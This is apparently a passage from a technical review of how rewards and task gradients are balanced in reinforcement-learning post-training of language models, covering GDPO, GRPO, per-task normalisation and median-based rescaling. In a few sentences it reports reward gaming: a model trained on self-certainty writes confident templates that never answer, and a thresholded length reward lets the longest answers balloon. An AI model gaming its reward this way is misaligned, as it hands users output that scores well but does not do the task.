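In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly one reward can dominate another. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems without using the known solutions. One reward was the share of sampled answers that agreed with a given answer, plus a small bonus for format. The other, called self-certainty, measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from an even spread over the vocabulary.

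When Joarder and colleagues added the rewards before normalising, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement throughout training. When they used GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, the two gradients were of similar size. They measured gradients with respect to the tokens' log-probabilities, not the network's weights, but they argue that the ratio is roughly the same for the weights because both signals reach them through the same network.

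On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, separate normalisation raised the best accuracy from 69.4% to 73.0%. At step 280, accuracy was 67.2% with separate normalisation and 46.5% with joint normalisation. The two versions may also have differed somewhat in total update size, because two uncorrelated normalised rewards, each weighted by 0.5, have a sum with a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the jointly normalised sum has a standard deviation of 1.

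The domination was harmful because self-certainty is a poor goal on its own. A model trained only on self-certainty learned to write short, confident templates that never reached an answer, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to zero. Normalising the rewards separately only delayed this collapse. Without an extra penalty on the tokens that contributed most to the loss of randomness, accuracy fell from a peak of 73.2% to 1.1% by step 260.

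### Do tasks with larger gradients learn more?

The experiments so far compare rewards within one task, while *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* compares tasks. The researchers trained three models with GRPO on programming, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, competition mathematics (MATH) and questions about financial reports. In a separate experiment, they mixed two sets of hard mathematics problems with basic arithmetic. They sampled the tasks equally often and used the same scoring rule for all tasks: 0 for a wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer.

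The squared gradients were up to 15 times as large for programming as for MATH, and up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for the other mathematics tasks. Taking square roots gives factors of about 3.9 for programming and 5.7 for arithmetic, the latter mentioned earlier. Reward scale can't explain these gaps, because the tasks shared a scoring rule and GRPO had already divided the rewards by each group's spread.

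The tasks with larger gradients didn't have larger gains in training reward. Programming had one of the smallest gains, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. Within a single task, however, larger gradients tended to accompany larger gains.

The researchers then sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, while giving every task at least a 10% chance. If the model could learn most from the tasks with the largest gradients, this should have raised average accuracy.

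| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

Average accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, though some of the differences were small. The study didn't test whether equalising the gradients would help. Practice on one mathematics task may also improve another, so a task's gain may not come from its own gradient alone.

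The researchers couldn't explain the gaps in gradient size between tasks by training reward, advantage size or length. Arithmetic had the largest gradients in its group and the shortest prompts. The financial questions produced much larger gradients than MATH at the same average advantage. The gaps may partly depend on how similar the examples in a task are. The study estimated the size of each task's *average* gradient, which is larger when different examples push the weights in the same direction. Simple arithmetic problems may push them in the same direction more than varied competition problems do.

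### Normalising each task

AgentRL, a 2025 system for training language models on several interactive tasks, normalises advantages again within each task. For each task in a batch, it subtracts the mean of all token advantages and divides by their standard deviation, according to *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation over the whole task compensates for uninformative groups. Suppose rewards differ within only 10% of a task's groups, and the advantages in those groups have a standard deviation of 1. The advantages in the other groups are all zero, so the standard deviation over the whole task is √0.1, or about 0.32. Dividing by it makes the nonzero advantages about 3.2 times as large. The task regains its influence, but that influence comes from a tenth of its prompts,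 so chance results on those prompts matter more.

Hu and colleagues argue that tasks still learn at different speeds when their advantages are equal. When they ran AgentRL on five tasks, including web shopping and database queries, the model's behaviour became nearly deterministic on some tasks while it was still exploring others. Updates for one group of tasks then interfered with the other. They therefore adjust PPO's limit on probability changes separately for each task. The usual limit of 0.2 can fall to 0.12 for tasks where the model's behaviour settles early and rise to 0.28 for those that still need exploration. They report higher average success than with AgentRL alone.

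Lv and colleagues replace GRPO's division by each prompt's standard deviation with one coefficient per task. They trained models to work with long documents on nine kinds of task, with rewards such as exact match, ranking quality and word overlap. For a task with N prompts in the batch, the divisor is

σ_task = √((σ₁² + σ₂² + ... + σ_N²) / N)

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the standard deviations of the rewards within each prompt. All prompts in a task share this divisor, so differences in how much their rewards vary remain intact.

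They don't pool all of a task's rewards because an advantage compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt score 0.7 and 0.9, and two answers to a hard one score 0.1 and 0.3. Each answer is 0.1 from its group's mean, so the divisor is 0.1. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.32, mostly because one prompt is harder than the other. Dividing by 0.32 would make the task's advantages about a third as large without correcting anything about the updates.

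Lv and colleagues measured how much the average size of the advantages varied between the nine tasks, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio was 0.54 without any division, 0.34 with ordinary GRPO and 0.18 with their coefficient. Their formula nearly guarantees the low ratio, since it gives every task the same root-mean-square advantage. The low ratio doesn't establish that the gradients were equally balanced, because the Meta study found that advantage size didn't predict gradient size across tasks.

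The new method raised test scores only slightly. On six long-document benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.2 with GRPO and 63.0 with the new method. The new method also weighted prompts by difficulty, so the 0.8-point gain can't be attributed to the task coefficient alone. With other settings for the difficulty weights, the average fell to 61.3 or 61.5, below ordinary GRPO. The training data mattered far more, as GRPO on the new data had already raised the average from 53.0 to 62.2.

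Among scores between 0 and 1 with the same average, right-or-wrong scores vary the most. At an average of 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.5, compared with 0.29 for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Lv and colleagues instead expect graded scores to vary more and therefore produce larger gradients. Graded scores can vary more within each prompt if the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails the right-or-wrong prompts. Difficulty can therefore determine which task dominates even when every reward has the same bounds.

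### Rescaling scores around the median

Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, rescale the rewards themselves before applying GRPO. They trained a model to describe medical videos and locate instruments and actions in them. The datasets differed greatly in difficulty. For locating instruments, the median score was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. For each combination of dataset and task, they convert a score x into

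r = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 · (x − median) / IQR))

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the scores. The median and IQR come from the scores of the model's answers before reinforcement learning. An answer with the median score earns a reward of 0.5 on every dataset, and all rewards stay between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | With rescaling | Without rescaling |
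|---|---|---|---|
| Locating instruments (overlap) | 0.177 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Surgical safety check (accuracy) | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.020 |
| Video summaries (score from 1 to 5) | 3.596 | 4.184 | 3.805 |
| Descriptions of a marked region (score from 1 to 5) | 2.757 | 3.442 | 3.469 |

Su and colleagues attribute the collapse that occurred without rescaling to easy datasets, whose higher rewards they say dominated the updates. But their version of GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels both a higher median and a wider scale. Performance on the safety check collapsed too, although it wasn't among the tasks used for reinforcement learning, which suggests that the damage to the model went beyond neglect of the harder datasets.

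The rescaling could have helped in other ways. The logistic curve changes the relative distances between answers' scores, which GRPO's division can't undo. The rescaling also puts different measures on a common scale before the program averages them. The reward for descriptions combines text similarity with a judge's score from 1 to 5, so without rescaling the judge's score could dominate, like the style score in the earlier example. Removing the rescaling did great harm in this system, but the experiment doesn't show which of these effects was responsible.

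### What a bounded reward can hide

Dividing a score from 0 to 100 by 100 puts it between 0 and 1 without losing any information. A logistic curve keeps the order of the scores but can nearly erase large differences. If a dataset has a median of 0.12 and an IQR of 0.1, scores of 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.996 and 0.99999, so training barely favors the better answer when a group also contains poor ones.

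The curve can also give a higher average rescaled reward to a model with a lower true average. A model that always scores 0.3 gets a rescaled reward of 0.996. A model that scores 0.1 half the time and 0.7 the other half has a higher true average, 0.4, but its average rescaled reward is only 0.68. Compressing rewards causes the same kind of reversal when outcomes depend on chance.

A strict threshold hides more of the differences between answers. If a programming task rewards only code that passes every test, a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same reward as one that passes none. On hard problems, every answer in a group may then get 0, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Rewarding the share of tests passed would still distinguish the answers. But if nearly correct code is useless to the user, the strict reward matches the goal better.

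The length reward used by Liu and colleagues doesn't measure how far an answer exceeds the limit, so answers of 4,001 and 8,000 tokens both earn 0. Under GRPO, the longest answers in each batch grew sharply after about 400 steps, although the average length reward stayed nearly perfect. The longest answers kept getting shorter under GDPO with the same reward, so the threshold wasn't the only cause of the growth, but it gave the model no incentive to produce a slightly overlong answer rather than one twice as long.
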